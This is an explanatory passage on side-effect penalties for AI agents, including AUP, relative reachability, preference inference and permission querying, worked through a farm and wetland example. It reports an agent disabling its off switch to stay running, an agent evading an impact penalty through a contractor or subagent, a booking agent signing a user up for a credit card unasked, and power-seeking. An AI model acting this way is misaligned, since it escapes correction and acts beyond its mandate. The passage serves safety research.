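Sampling also makes the halving problem worse. In a landscape of ten independent parts, half of all states have the aquifer intact. If the agent ruins the aquifer first, a random sample of ten states will almost certainly include some of these, so the agent is penalized. If the other nine parts are already gone, ruining the aquifer removes only one state in 1,024. A sample of ten would miss that state 99% of the time, and the agent would then receive no penalty for ruining the aquifer.

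Later work has mostly avoided the full calculation. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) checks whether language-model agents can undo the changes they are about to make with software tools, such as booking a flight or editing a customer's record. A person lists in advance which tools undo which others, and how completely. Before each change, the program looks for a sequence of tools that would reverse it and scores the sequence from 0 to 1 by its weakest step. It blocks the change if the score is below 0.8.

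Kang and colleagues tested six models on airline, retail and telecom tasks, and the check improved average task performance in only eight of the 18 combinations. Four models improved on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. The model that scored highest on airline tasks without the check fell from 0.66 to 0.54 with it. These scores measure task performance, and Kang and colleagues caution that the scores don't directly show how much harm the check prevented. They also describe the reversing sequence as a hypothesis about recovery, not a proof.

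Scoring by the weakest step brings back the problem of the hundred vases, because a plan with one irreversible step scores zero, the same as a plan with many. The handwritten relations also bring back the problem of the missing aquifer. A tool with a listed inverse can pass the check even if it has another effect that nobody wrote down.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes relative reachability but builds on attainable utility preservation, which replaces the list of states with a set of other goals.

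## Does keeping other goals attainable protect a resource?

An agent with attainable utility preservation (AUP) loses reward whenever an action changes how well it could pursue its *auxiliary goals*, which are goals it isn't actually pursuing. In the first experiments these goals were randomly generated, the method's inventor, Alex Turner, said on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021). The penalty might stop the agent from draining the wetland if doing so would alter many of its other abilities, even though none of the goals mentions a wetland.

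### The penalty and its scale

The agent's ability to achieve a goal is the total reward it could collect if that goal were its only one. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be its ability to achieve auxiliary goal i if it takes action a in state s and from then on does whatever serves goal i best. Let Qᵢ(s, ∅) be the same quantity if it first does nothing for one step. Turner and colleagues define

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

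Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s),

where both sums run over all the auxiliary goals and R is the task reward. The comparison with one step of doing nothing is the stepwise inaction baseline. Dividing by the scale turns the penalty into a share of the agent's total ability, so it stays the same if the designer multiplies every auxiliary reward by a thousand.

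Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as the designer's belief about how wrong the task reward might be. In their experiments, λ had a natural upper limit of 1. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 but ended the episode, so the agent could achieve nothing else afterward. This incurred the full penalty of λ, leaving the agent with 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, that total was negative and the agent never finished its task.

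### Why random goals might be enough

Turner and colleagues describe design as a repeated process in which people give the agent a reward, see what it does and correct the reward. A correction is useless if the agent has already destroyed what it would need to earn the corrected reward. The agent should therefore preserve its ability to achieve the correct goal, even though nobody can yet tell it what that goal is.

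AUP's central claim is that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals are correlated. Someone who goes hiking can't get to the airport as quickly, although the two activities seem unrelated. A robot that wrecks an expensive factory machine becomes less able to make every product that needs the machine. If most goals are connected in this way, an agent that preserves its ability to achieve a few random goals will often preserve its ability to achieve the correct one too, even if the correct one isn't among them.

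### Five small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested the claim in five gridworlds. In the box world, the agent should not push the box into a corner. In another, it should get past a pacing person without bumping into them. In a third, it should leave an off switch working, even though it will then shut down before reaching its goal. The fourth has a vase on a conveyor belt. In the fifth, the agent should not stop a moving pallet from reaching a person.

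Each auxiliary goal gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. The agent had 30 of these goals by default, with λ at 0.67, and learned over 6,000 episodes. The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome. Each AUP variant changes one feature of the full method.

| Agent | Box | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
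| AUP without forecasts | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, inaction baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, only decreases count | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |

Five random goals were enough in the box world. If abilities were unrelated, a designer would have to generate an enormous number of them before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects".

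The table's comparison of AUP with relative reachability is better evidence for using a stepwise baseline and penalizing increases as well as decreases than for using goals instead of states. Relative reachability is a special case of AUP in which each auxiliary goal is to be in one particular state, and Turner and colleagues expect that it would also succeed in all five worlds with that baseline and penalty.

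Increases in ability are penalized because of the off switch. An agent that disables its off switch can achieve many goals that it could not achieve after a shutdown. Disabling the switch therefore increases the agent's ability compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on decreases alone would not apply.

The same world shows why the agent needs forecasts. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and γ is 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. So the penalty before scaling is only 1. If the agent instead forecasts what happens when it keeps doing nothing, it compares being on with being off, and the difference is about 250.

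### One learned goal in a larger world

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states, compared with dozens in the earlier gridworlds. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent earns reward for creating grey cells in marked places or removing red ones. The reward does not depend on the fragile green patterns nearby, which makes them a simple version of a resource that looks idle. The researchers scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with what they would have been without the agent.

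In a world this large, the agent would have needed far too much experience to learn to achieve a goal that gives a random reward in every state. Instead, it explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress each view of the game into a single number, which became the reward for the only auxiliary goal. The agent spent another million steps learning to achieve this goal, then trained on its real task with the penalty.

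The table compares the AUP agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% as many | higher |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% | lower |
| Create grey cells while new yellow cells keep appearing | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

One arbitrary goal therefore protected many patterns that the task reward ignored, with little loss of reward and sometimes a gain. The researchers had not expected this. They suspect that destroying patterns makes the agent worse at almost any goal, so a single goal is enough to detect the damage. But this explanation doesn't account for all the results. Raising the number of auxiliary goals to four or eight made the side effects worse, whereas more goals had helped in the small gridworlds. When λ rose well above its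 usual final value of 0.1, the agent stopped moving.

A cruder method, which penalized every cell that differed from its initial value, left fewer side effects than AUP in two of the tasks. It failed when new yellow cells kept appearing. The agent then wandered and usually earned no reward. So a direct penalty on the right variable, such as the wetland's water table, can outperform AUP when little else is changing.

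AUP has the advantage of penalizing easily reversible changes only lightly. If the agent can get from one state to another and back within k steps each way, its ability to achieve any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 differs by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) across the two states. An agent could therefore move a crate aside and put it back later with only a small penalty. But AUP, like relative reachability, would also penalize draining the wetland only lightly if the agent's model wrongly predicted that people could soon restore it.

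The researchers also warn that the agent may have distant effects that don't appear in its auxiliary values. In SafeLife, the fragile patterns were where the agent worked, and it could see the 25 by 25 cells around it. The town's wells, however, may be kilometres from the ditch.

### Draining the wetland with three goals

Suppose the farm agent has three auxiliary goals: farming, building and storing water. Draining the wetland brings a task reward of 0.3, doing nothing brings 0, and λ is 1. The agent's model predicts these abilities:

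| | Farming | Building | Storing water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Drain | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The changes are 1, 1 and 8, which add up to 10, and the agent's total ability if it does nothing is 20. The scaled penalty is 10/20 = 0.5, which exceeds the reward of 0.3, so the agent leaves the wetland alone.

If the designer never thought of water storage and used only the other two goals, the penalty would fall to 2/10 = 0.2, and the agent would drain the wetland. If only decreases counted, the penalty would be 8/20 = 0.4 with all three goals and zero without water storage.

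The penalty can sometimes reflect the loss of a resource that none of the goals mention. Suppose the set contains only farming and building, but the agent's model predicts that if the wetland is drained, floods will keep washing away new buildings on the land or in the town. Draining then lowers the ability to build from 5 to 1. With farming still rising from 5 to 6, the penalty is 5/10 = 0.5, and the agent doesn't drain the wetland. It doesn't need to be told that flood storage is valuable, because its model connects flood storage to its ability to build.

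For the reverse case, suppose water storage is in the set, but the model treats all stored water as groundwater fed by rain and has no path from the wetland to the aquifer. It predicts an ability of 10 whether or not the agent drains the wetland, so the penalty is (1 + 1 + 0)/20 = 0.1.

| Auxiliary goals | Agent's model | Penalty on all changes | Penalty on decreases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | complete | 0.5 | 0.4 |
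| No water storage | omits floods | 0.2 | 0 |
| No water storage | includes floods | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| All three | omits the aquifer's source | 0.1 | 0 |

The penalty in the last row is even lower than it would be if the designer had left water storage out. The water storage goal adds 10 to the scale but nothing to the penalty before scaling, so it dilutes the effect of the other goals. With a complete model and all three goals, adding eight unrelated goals, each at a constant level of 10, would raise the scale to 100 and reduce the penalty from 0.5 to 0.1. More goals help only if the model predicts that draining would affect them.

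An agent using AUP therefore needs to know what a resource does, though not what it is worth. Rustagi and Saisubramanian describe agents that lack this knowledge. Each agent's model contains everything it needs for its own task but nothing about the joint effects of the agents' actions outside their tasks. An agent that calculated its auxiliary abilities with such a model would find no change in them.

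A designer could avoid needing a complete model by making a physical condition one of the goals, such as keeping the water table within 20 centimetres of the surface. But a single goal can have little influence among the others, and a direct penalty on the water table would be a simpler way to achieve the same effect.

### Random goals in a large landscape

Using goals that assign a random number to every state seems to avoid having to choose goals. Whether these goals protect the wetland depends on how many other states the agent could still reach without it.

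The earlier landscape has ten parts, each intact or permanently destroyed. If the agent can settle in any state that is still possible, it can collect the highest random number among those states. With n such states and random numbers between 0 and 1, that highest number averages n/(n + 1). Destroying one more part halves n, and with many random goals the scaled penalty for this is about 1/(n + 2).

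| Parts still intact | Reachable states | Penalty for the next loss, random goals | Penalty for the next loss, relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.029 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.167 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.001 |

Random goals therefore have the opposite problem to relative reachability. Losing the last marsh now brings the largest penalty, which is closer to how people value scarce things. But the penalty for losing the first is almost zero, because among hundreds of remaining states, another nearly always has a high random number. λ would have to be above 300 for the agent to give up a reward of 0.3 to keep the first marsh.

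In the box world, a small penalty can be enough to prevent harm because the safe route is only slightly longer than the harmful one. Draining a wetland brings a larger gain, so preventing it may require a larger penalty. The single goal in SafeLife also differed because it came from a network that summarized the whole view, and destroying a pattern could change that summary.

### A penalty on making land useful

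When water storage is missing from the set, the remaining penalty of 0.2 comes entirely from gains in the agent's ability to farm and build. This penalty may still protect the wetland. People usually convert idle-looking land because they can do more with it afterwards, so penalizing new abilities discourages conversion even if nobody knows what purpose the land served. If the penalty counts only decreases in ability, the agent here can convert the wetland without penalty.

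Whether the protection holds depends on λ. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Suppose the farm agent could instead repair its irrigation for a reward of 0.2 and a scaled penalty of 0.05. It would start repairing irrigation once λ fell below 4, but would drain the wetland only below 1.5. A designer who stopped lowering λ at 3 would have a useful agent that left the wetland intact.

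The farming company might want to lower λ further to get the extra wheat. In a discussion on Turner's website, *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, one contributor calls it wishful thinking to assume that people wouldn't let things go wrong gradually, and compares this to assuming slow environmental disasters never happen.

The penalty can also be as high for land that really is idle as it is for the wetland. Suppose clearing a derelict car park would also raise the agent's abilities to farm and build from 5 to 6. With those two goals the penalty is again 0.2, so any λ high enough to stop the agent from clearing the wetland for a reward of 0.3 also stops it from clearing the car park for the same reward.

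The agent would incur a larger penalty for restoring the wetland than for draining it. Suppose someone has already drained the wetland and the agent could reflood it. Its abilities would change from 6, 6 and 2 back to 5, 5 and 10. The total change is 10, as before, but the scale is now only 14, so the penalty is 0.71, compared with 0.5 for draining. Counting only decreases would reduce the restoration penalty to 2/14, or 0.14, but an agent with that rule would disable its off switch.

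### Whose abilities count?

The agent calculates what it could do, which may differ from what the town could do. Suppose the farming company owns a pipeline to a distant reservoir. Draining the wetland then lowers the agent's own ability to store water only from 10 to 9. The penalty is 3/20 = 0.15, so the agent drains the wetland, and the town's wells run low. A more capable agent would usually have more ways to replace what the wetland does, so its abilities would be a poorer guide to the town's.

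*Be Considerate* criticizes AUP, relative reachability and the future-task method for considering only the agent's own future abilities. It proposes adding to the agent's reward, when the agent finishes its task, an amount proportional to

Σ P(V) · V(s′),

where s′ is the final state, each V is a value function that somebody else might have, and P(V) is its probability. The designer multiplies the sum by a *caring coefficient*, which sets how heavily other people's prospects count. The designer doesn't have to know how many people there are or what they will do.

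Suppose the farm's later residents are equally likely to need the wells or to want building land. Draining the wetland lowers the value for well users from 10 to 2 and raises it for builders from 5 to 6, so the probability-weighted sum falls from 7.5 to 4. With a caring coefficient of 1, this loss of 3.5 outweighs the reward of 0.3. A second version of the formula ignores improvements over the starting state, which makes the loss 4. A third counts only the worst-off value function, so the value falls from 5 (for builders) to 2 (for well users). All three versions protect the wetland, but none would if the designer had assigned well users a probability of zero.

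The value functions can also supply knowledge of causes. If researchers had estimated V from towns that had lost their wetlands, V might be lower for well users near drained land, even though the agent's model did not link the wetland to the wells. But somebody would first have had to notice the pattern.

*Be Considerate* also covers natural processes "such as climate or waterways". A river has no preferences, so a designer would have to write its value function, perhaps by assigning 1 for each day the floodplain stays wet. That function would have worked for the Kissimmee, but the designer would have had to know which property of the river to reward.

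Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, use a garden example to illustrate the choice of caring coefficients. An AI agent, Alice and Bob each want to reach an exit, and each loses 1 for every step they take. The shortest path crosses Alice's flowers, and she loses 20 if anyone walks on them. With a coefficient of zero for Alice, the agent tramples the flowers, and with a coefficient of 1 it goes around. With a coefficient of 10, Alice's loss counts as 200, so the agent accepts a loss of 50 to build a fence, which forces Bob to take the longer path too.

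The method also has loopholes. *Be Considerate* notes that an agent rewarded for leaving others no worse off might cause damage and then do just enough good to make up for it. The farm agent could drain the wetland and build the town a water main, which would replace the wetland's known function but not any undiscovered ones. An agent that is penalized when it finishes its task may also avoid finishing. *Be Considerate* proves that the agent will finish if, among other conditions, every step of the task has a negative reward. Farming doesn't meet this condition, because each harvest has a positive reward.

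*From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) observes that AUP protects a single agent's future options, and proposes protecting a supervisor's options to intervene in a growing group of agents. On the farm, this could mean that the town always keeps the power to close the ditches. That would help only if somebody noticed the falling wells early enough that closing the ditches could still save the peat.

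*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) replaces the penalty with a veto. Its filter permits an action only if it keeps the worst possible future harm to people at the lowest level that can be guaranteed. The paper proves that harm then never exceeds the level guaranteed at the start, whatever the agent's own reward. But the filter requires a harm grade for every action, and draining the wetland would get a grade of zero if nobody knows about the aquifer.

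### Contracts and subagents

An agent may also avoid the penalty by having something else do the work. In a post called *Appendix*, Stuart Armstrong argues that in many circumstances an agent can build a subagent, which can then become very powerful, without either step triggering the AUP penalty.

On the farm, this could happen through a contract. Suppose the agent hires a contractor to drain the wetland next year and can cancel at any time. Signing the contract hardly changes the agent's ability to store water, because an agent that wanted to store water would cancel. The agent then does nothing, which never incurs a penalty under the stepwise baseline, and the contractor drains the wetland. Forecasts would reveal the damage only if they ran past the start of the work. Armstrong found that if forecasts assume the agent follows some other policy, a subagent can evade them by behaving harmlessly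 for as long as the agent follows that policy. If the forecasts assume that the agent does nothing, the subagent is never completely free, because the agent also does nothing in reality.

Turner replied in 2020 with a redesigned penalty that drops the auxiliary goals and penalizes the agent for becoming more able to achieve its own task. The theory is that agents cause catastrophes mainly by gaining power for their own ends. A subagent that kept this ability low would also stop the agent from benefiting. Armstrong answered that the agent could still restrict its own future actions, so that its measured ability stayed low while the subagent did the work. Turner largely agreed.

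The redesign would change which resources the penalty protects. The new penalty would discourage draining the wetland, because draining it makes the farm agent better able to grow crops. But it would not penalize damage that gives the agent no new ability. Manufacturers gained nothing from destroying ozone, so this penalty would have given them no reason to spare the ozone layer.

### Other evaluators and later instructions

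A later paper, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, lists several drawbacks of AUP, including the need to calculate the best possible result for every auxiliary goal. Its method keeps the form of AUP's penalty but replaces those results with scores from a group of evaluators, and it adjusts λ during use. The evaluators can be smaller AI models or simple safety checks, and they don't have to share a standard of what is good. The penalty adds up how much each evaluator's score for an action differs from its score for a cautious default.

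For the farm, one evaluator could be a hydrologist's groundwater model. It would include the link between the wetland and the wells that the agent's own model lacks, so nobody would have to rebuild the agent's model. If none of the evaluators included that link, their scores would not reflect any loss of well water.

In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) recasts the problem as a game between a person and an AI. The AI doesn't know its true objective until the person reveals it later. Until then, the best the AI can do is maximize its expected performance over a range of plausible objectives.

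Suppose there is a 60% chance that the person will ask for farming and a 40% chance that they will ask for water storage. Using the abilities in the earlier table, keeping the wetland gives an expected ability of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7, and draining it gives 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4. The agent therefore keeps the wetland, even though farming is the more likely request. If someone has already drained it, the same comparison favours restoring it, which AUP would penalize.

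The agent keeps the wetland because it expects to learn something before it has to choose, as with quasi-option value. It now needs a probability for each objective, a requirement that AUP's random goals were meant to avoid. The person can also ask for water storage only after learning that the town needs it, and with an aquifer, that may be years after the ditches are dug.

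## Can an agent find out what matters by watching more or by asking?

A penalty on lost abilities fails to protect the aquifer if the agent's model has no link between the wetland and the wells. Designers could try to fill such gaps by giving the agent more variables to watch, having it infer what people value from what they have left alone, or having it ask them. The agent could also pay for an investigation before it acts.

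### Twenty billion questions

Armstrong and Levinstein proposed tracking a vast number of unrelated quantities, an approach they called "twenty billion questions". Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, and the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io. The designer divides each quantity into ranges, and two possible worlds count as the same if every quantity falls in the same range in both. The penalty is the largest difference that turning the agent on makes to the probability of any one combination of ranges.

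The variables can include ones nobody cares about, such as how fast Io rotates, because each additional variable makes it harder for the agent to find a high-impact plan that disturbs none of them. The designer doesn't have to measure the variables precisely, but must leave out any that directly reveal whether the agent is on, such as its own electricity use.

The stated aim is to catch an AI "before it initiates sweeping changes to the world". Draining 40 hectares of marsh changes nothing in Dhaka or on Io. Adding the local water table to the list may add little to the penalty, which counts only the largest difference in the probability of any one combination of values. Suppose the water table is certain to be high if the agent stays off and low if it drains the wetland, and the list also contains ten other quantities that are each equally likely to be high or low whatever the agent does.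 If the agent stays off, each of the 1,024 combinations with a high water table has a probability of 1/1,024. If it drains the wetland, each has a probability of zero. The largest difference is therefore 1/1,024, or about 0.001, although the wetland is certain to disappear. With 30 other quantities, it would be about one in a billion.

An agent that seized control and fixed all 11 quantities would put all the probability on one combination and receive a penalty of almost 1. So this penalty is good at detecting sweeping control but poor at detecting a local loss. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions might also work. Adding up the differences over all combinations and halving the total would give a penalty of 1 for draining the wetland, but also for any other guaranteed change in a listed variable, however trivial.

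A slow loss can be hard to detect too. If the designer records groundwater in ranges of 50 centimetres and pumping lowers it by 1 centimetre a year, a year of pumping has about a 2% chance of moving the level into a lower range. The comparison would have to extend decades ahead to register the whole loss.

Another of their measures needs no list of variables. Under it, an AI has low impact if someone would need a great deal of randomly sampled data from the future world to tell that the AI had been on. They compare such an AI to a 19th-century Londoner who left no trace in any record. But if the AI drained a wetland, most of the evidence would be in one valley, and a random sample of the world's data could easily miss it.

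### The plant that minimizes its waste

Watching a variable that looks relevant can also make an agent's behaviour worse. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and earns reward for production. Various reactions make the product, each producing different waste, and the agent receives a penalty for the mass of waste it releases.

Suppose one reaction makes 10 units of product and 2 tonnes of poison, and another makes 10 units of product and 5 tonnes of oxygen. If the agent is penalized λ for each tonne released, its reward is 10 − 2λ for the first reaction and 10 − 5λ for the second. It releases the poison when λ is between 0 and 5 and shuts the plant down when λ is above 5, so no penalty strength makes it prefer the oxygen.

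Separate variables for poison and oxygen wouldn't help if the penalty still added up tonnes. The agent would know exactly how much poison it was releasing, but somebody would have to tell it that a tonne of poison is worse than a tonne of oxygen. Even a penalty weighted correctly for toxicity would have permitted CFCs, which aren't toxic. The penalty on mass can also discourage improvements. Lindner and colleagues note that if the agent found a free way to capture carbon dioxide, an impact penalty would discourage the agent from using it.

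### Inferring values from what people left alone

Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be harmful on average because they disrupt a status quo that may reflect what people want. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues turned this idea into a method for learning which changes people would mind.

In their main example, a person called Alice has been living in a room with a fragile vase. A robot arrives, sees the vase intact, and considers what Alice might care about. If she didn't mind breaking vases, she would probably have walked straight through this one at some point. The robot formalizes this by giving each feature of the room, such as the number of broken vases, an unknown weight. For any set of weights θ, it calculates how likely Alice was to leave the room in the state it observes, s₀:

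p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ),

where the sum covers every history that ends in s₀. The calculation assumes that Alice usually takes the better action, but chooses almost at random when her options are about equally good. The robot adopts the weights that make the observed state most likely and combines them with the reward for its task.

Shah and colleagues compared the method against two penalties and an agent that followed only its task reward. The table shows which agents behaved as desired.

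| Situation | Task reward only | Penalty on changed features | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the path | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Moving toy train | no | no | yes | yes |
| Apples to pick | no | no | no | yes |
| Train needs batteries, reward covers this | yes | with a small penalty | with a small penalty | yes |
| Train needs batteries, reward omits this | no | no | no | yes |
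| Vase far from Alice's path | no | yes | yes | no |

The agent penalized for changing features broke the toy train immediately, because that kept the train in one place. In the battery tasks, the robot saw that one battery was missing and the train was running, and inferred that Alice accepted the use of batteries. The penalties discouraged using batteries, even though this side effect was useful.

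The method failed on the last task because Alice would never have gone near the distant vase. She would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot gave it almost no weight and broke it. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it also considered routes on which she would have had to avoid the vase, so it avoided the vase too.

### How much an intact wetland reveals

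The same reasoning works for the farm. Suppose the agent starts with a 0.2 probability that people value the wetland. If they do, it would still be intact with probability 0.9, and if they don't, with probability 0.3, since somebody would probably have drained it by now. The agent sees that it is intact, so the probability that people value it becomes

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18/0.42 ≈ 0.43.

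Suppose draining the wetland brings a gain of 3, and losing it is a loss of 10 if it is valued. Raising the probability that it is valued from 0.2 to 0.43 raises the expected loss from 2 to 4.3, so the agent keeps the wetland instead of draining it.

The agent can learn to spare the wetland without knowing why people value it. If earlier farmers spared it because their wells ran low whenever someone dug a ditch, the agent can learn to do the same even if its model doesn't link the wetland to the aquifer.

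The strength of the evidence depends on whether people could have drained the wetland and had reason to. If the neighbours drained every other marsh in the valley, an unvalued one might have had only a 0.1 chance of surviving, and the probability that this one is valued would rise to 0.69. If nobody owned suitable machinery until last year, the wetland would have been equally likely to survive whether or not anyone valued it, and the probability would stay at 0.2.

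The ozone layer before CFCs is an extreme case of this. Nobody had the means to destroy it, so it would have been intact whether or not people valued it, and its survival was no evidence of its value. Shah and colleagues make the same point about oxygen. The atmosphere suits people "in spite of" their actions, so the method would not infer that people want to keep it that way. Shah and colleagues consider this a minor limitation for household robots but a possibly important one for more capable systems.

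People's behavior also gives no evidence of a function they haven't discovered, because they treat the wetland the same whether or not it has that function. The agent might still preserve the function by luck, if it correctly infers that residents like the wetland's birds.

The method can also mistake people's errors for their preferences. Suppose the agent arrives after the wetland has gone. With the same numbers, its probability that people value such a wetland falls from 0.2 to 0.02/0.58, or about 0.03. An agent that arrived at the Aral Sea in 1987 could have concluded that people wanted cotton and didn't much mind losing the sea.

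In *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) give a household example of this problem. Bob's room may be messy because he is too busy to clean it, so the mess doesn't show how clean he wants it to be. They extended the method to simulated robots by training neural networks to work backwards from the observed state. From a single snapshot of a robot built for running, balanced on its front leg, the program learned to keep the robot balanced fairly well, although the robot sometimes fell over.

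Lindner, Shah and colleagues also tested a simpler program that ignored history and rewarded any state resembling the snapshots. Given ten snapshots of a robot running backwards, it scored 12,829, against 7,917 for the full method, but it failed to balance a pendulum or to copy the balancing robot. The simpler program has an advantage for natural systems. If ozone were among its features, it would try to keep the ozone layer as it was, whether or not anyone could have changed it. The researchers argue that an agent should separate what people designed from what they couldn't control, which makes sense in a house, but outdoors it removes protection from whatever people never had the power to damage.

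### Asking which features may change

People can also tell an agent what it may change. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of the world into those the agent knows it may change, those it knows it must not, and those it is unsure about. The agent treats changing any feature in the third group as forbidden until someone gives permission.

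In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The shortest route would dirty a carpet, and the others involve opening a door and perhaps moving boxes. The robot first works out which features it would want to change under at least one set of permissions. It doesn't need to ask about a box that isn't in the way on any good route.

If the agent can ask about only a few features, it chooses them by *minimax regret*. The regret of a set of questions is how much better the agent could have done by asking a different set, and the agent picks the set whose worst-case regret is smallest. In 1,500 simulated offices with ten carpets each, the algorithm found the best questions without checking every combination. Its advantage over a simpler method was greatest when the agent could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant.

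This version assumes the robot already has a safe route. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), by the same researchers, covers the case where the robot has none and tries to find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

One of their examples transfers easily to the farm. Suppose the agent has to lay a pipe by one of two routes. Both cut through the wetland's bank, but one also crosses a hedge and the other a footpath. The agent estimates a 50% chance of getting permission for the bank and 60% for each of the others. If it asks about the bank first, it needs 1.7 questions on average, because a refusal rules out both routes, compared with 2.24 if it starts with the hedge.

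An agent could also use an impact measure to decide when to ask. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback, instead of subtracting the penalty from the reward. But the agent would still not ask about the aquifer if its model predicted no effect on it.

The agent has to ask while the answer can still change the outcome. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024) discusses an agent that books a flight and also signs the user up for a credit card to get a better price. The paper suggests summarizing such changes afterwards, but notes that people sometimes need to hear about them beforehand so they can intervene. A summary sent after the peat has dried out would come too late for that.

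### When the people asked don't know

In both versions of the querying method, the person sorts every feature into "may change" or "may not change", with no option for "don't know". This can make asking more dangerous than not asking. Before it asks, the agent leaves the wetland alone because it treats changing it as forbidden. If it then asks a resident who doesn't know that the wetland feeds the wells, the resident sees an unused marsh and says it may change, so the agent drains it.

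The agent could accept "I don't know" as an answer and treat the wetland as off limits in that case. This would help when people realize they lack information, but not when someone who is unaware of the aquifer confidently gives permission. A careful hydrologist might also say "I don't know" about every field on the farm, which would leave the agent nothing to do.

The agent could instead treat permission as evidence. Suppose it starts with the earlier 0.43 probability that the wetland matters. An informed resident would refuse permission if the wetland mattered, and an uninformed one would always agree. If a resident has a 90% chance of being informed, a yes lowers the probability to 0.07. With a 50% chance it falls to 0.27, and with no chance it stays at 0.43. Given the earlier costs, the agent should drain the wetland in the first two cases and keep it in the third. Asking ten more residents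 would add little if they all lacked the same fact.

Saisubramanian and colleagues list other weaknesses of human feedback. It is expensive to collect and can be biased or late, and people may not describe the world in the same terms as the agent. The querying methods assume that people understand the features the agent asks about. A resident can answer a question about a hedge but may not be able to answer one about the pressure in a layer of clay.

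### Paying to find out first

When nobody knows what matters, the agent or its owner can investigate. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) includes a result for an agent with a fixed chance of learning its true objective at each step. The result doesn't cover agents that can use resources to learn sooner.

The wetland example shows roughly how much an investigation is worth. If the probability that draining does harm is 0.43, draining has an expected value of 3 − 4.3 = −1.3, so the agent keeps the wetland and gains nothing from it. Suppose the wetland could matter only because of the wells, and a hydrologist could check for a connection by putting a harmless tracer in the marsh and looking for it in the wells. A perfect test would let the agent drain the wetland in the 57% of cases where this is harmless, for an average gain of 1.7, which is the most the test could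 be worth.

A test that detects a real link only 80% of the time is worth about 1.1. One that detects it less than 43% of the time is worth nothing, because the agent should keep the wetland even after a negative result.

This calculation works only if the agent's objective counts the loss of the wetland. An agent rewarded only for crops would not pay for the tracer, even if it strongly suspected a link. Neither would an agent certain that no link existed, so people may have to order the investigation themselves.

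If nobody has thought of a function, nobody will know to test for it. Routine measurements sometimes reveal it anyway, as ozone readings in Antarctica revealed an unexpected loss, but only after the damage has begun.

The table compares the four approaches on the three kinds of hidden value.

| Approach | Missing from the objective (flood storage) | Missing from the model (the aquifer) | Undiscovered |
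|---|---|---|---|
| Watching many variables | if the list includes the wetland and gives it enough weight | same | same |
| Inferring from what people left alone | if people knew and could have drained it | same | only by luck |
| Asking | if the person knows | if the person knows | no, and permission may remove existing protection |
| Investigating first | yes, by surveying residents | yes, by testing for the link | rarely |

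Watching scores the same in every column because one variable, such as the level of the Aral Sea, can cover several functions, including ones no one has discovered.

### Side effects on what people know

An agent can also change what people are able to find out. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) study side effects on knowledge and belief. A robot can create a false belief by secretly changing something, or move objects so that nobody knows where they are. Even a true belief can do harm. For example, if a virtual assistant truthfully tells Bob that the mall is open during a pandemic, he may go there and get infected.

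*Be Considerate* gives an agent extra reward for leaving other people able to achieve their goals. In an extension of this method, the extra reward depends on both the final state of the world and what those people have observed, since people act on what they have seen.

In a simulated kitchen, a robot cooked with dishes and utensils from two cupboards, and then a person came in to look for one of these items. The person couldn't see into closed cupboards and hadn't watched the robot. Without the extra reward, the robot put everything in the nearest cupboard. A person looking for the dishes then needed 7 extra steps to find them, and a person who would check only one cupboard never found them. With the extra reward, the robot took 4 more steps to return each item to where the person expected it. In another test, it walked around a "wet floor" sign that it would otherwise have knocked over,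 and the person didn't slip.

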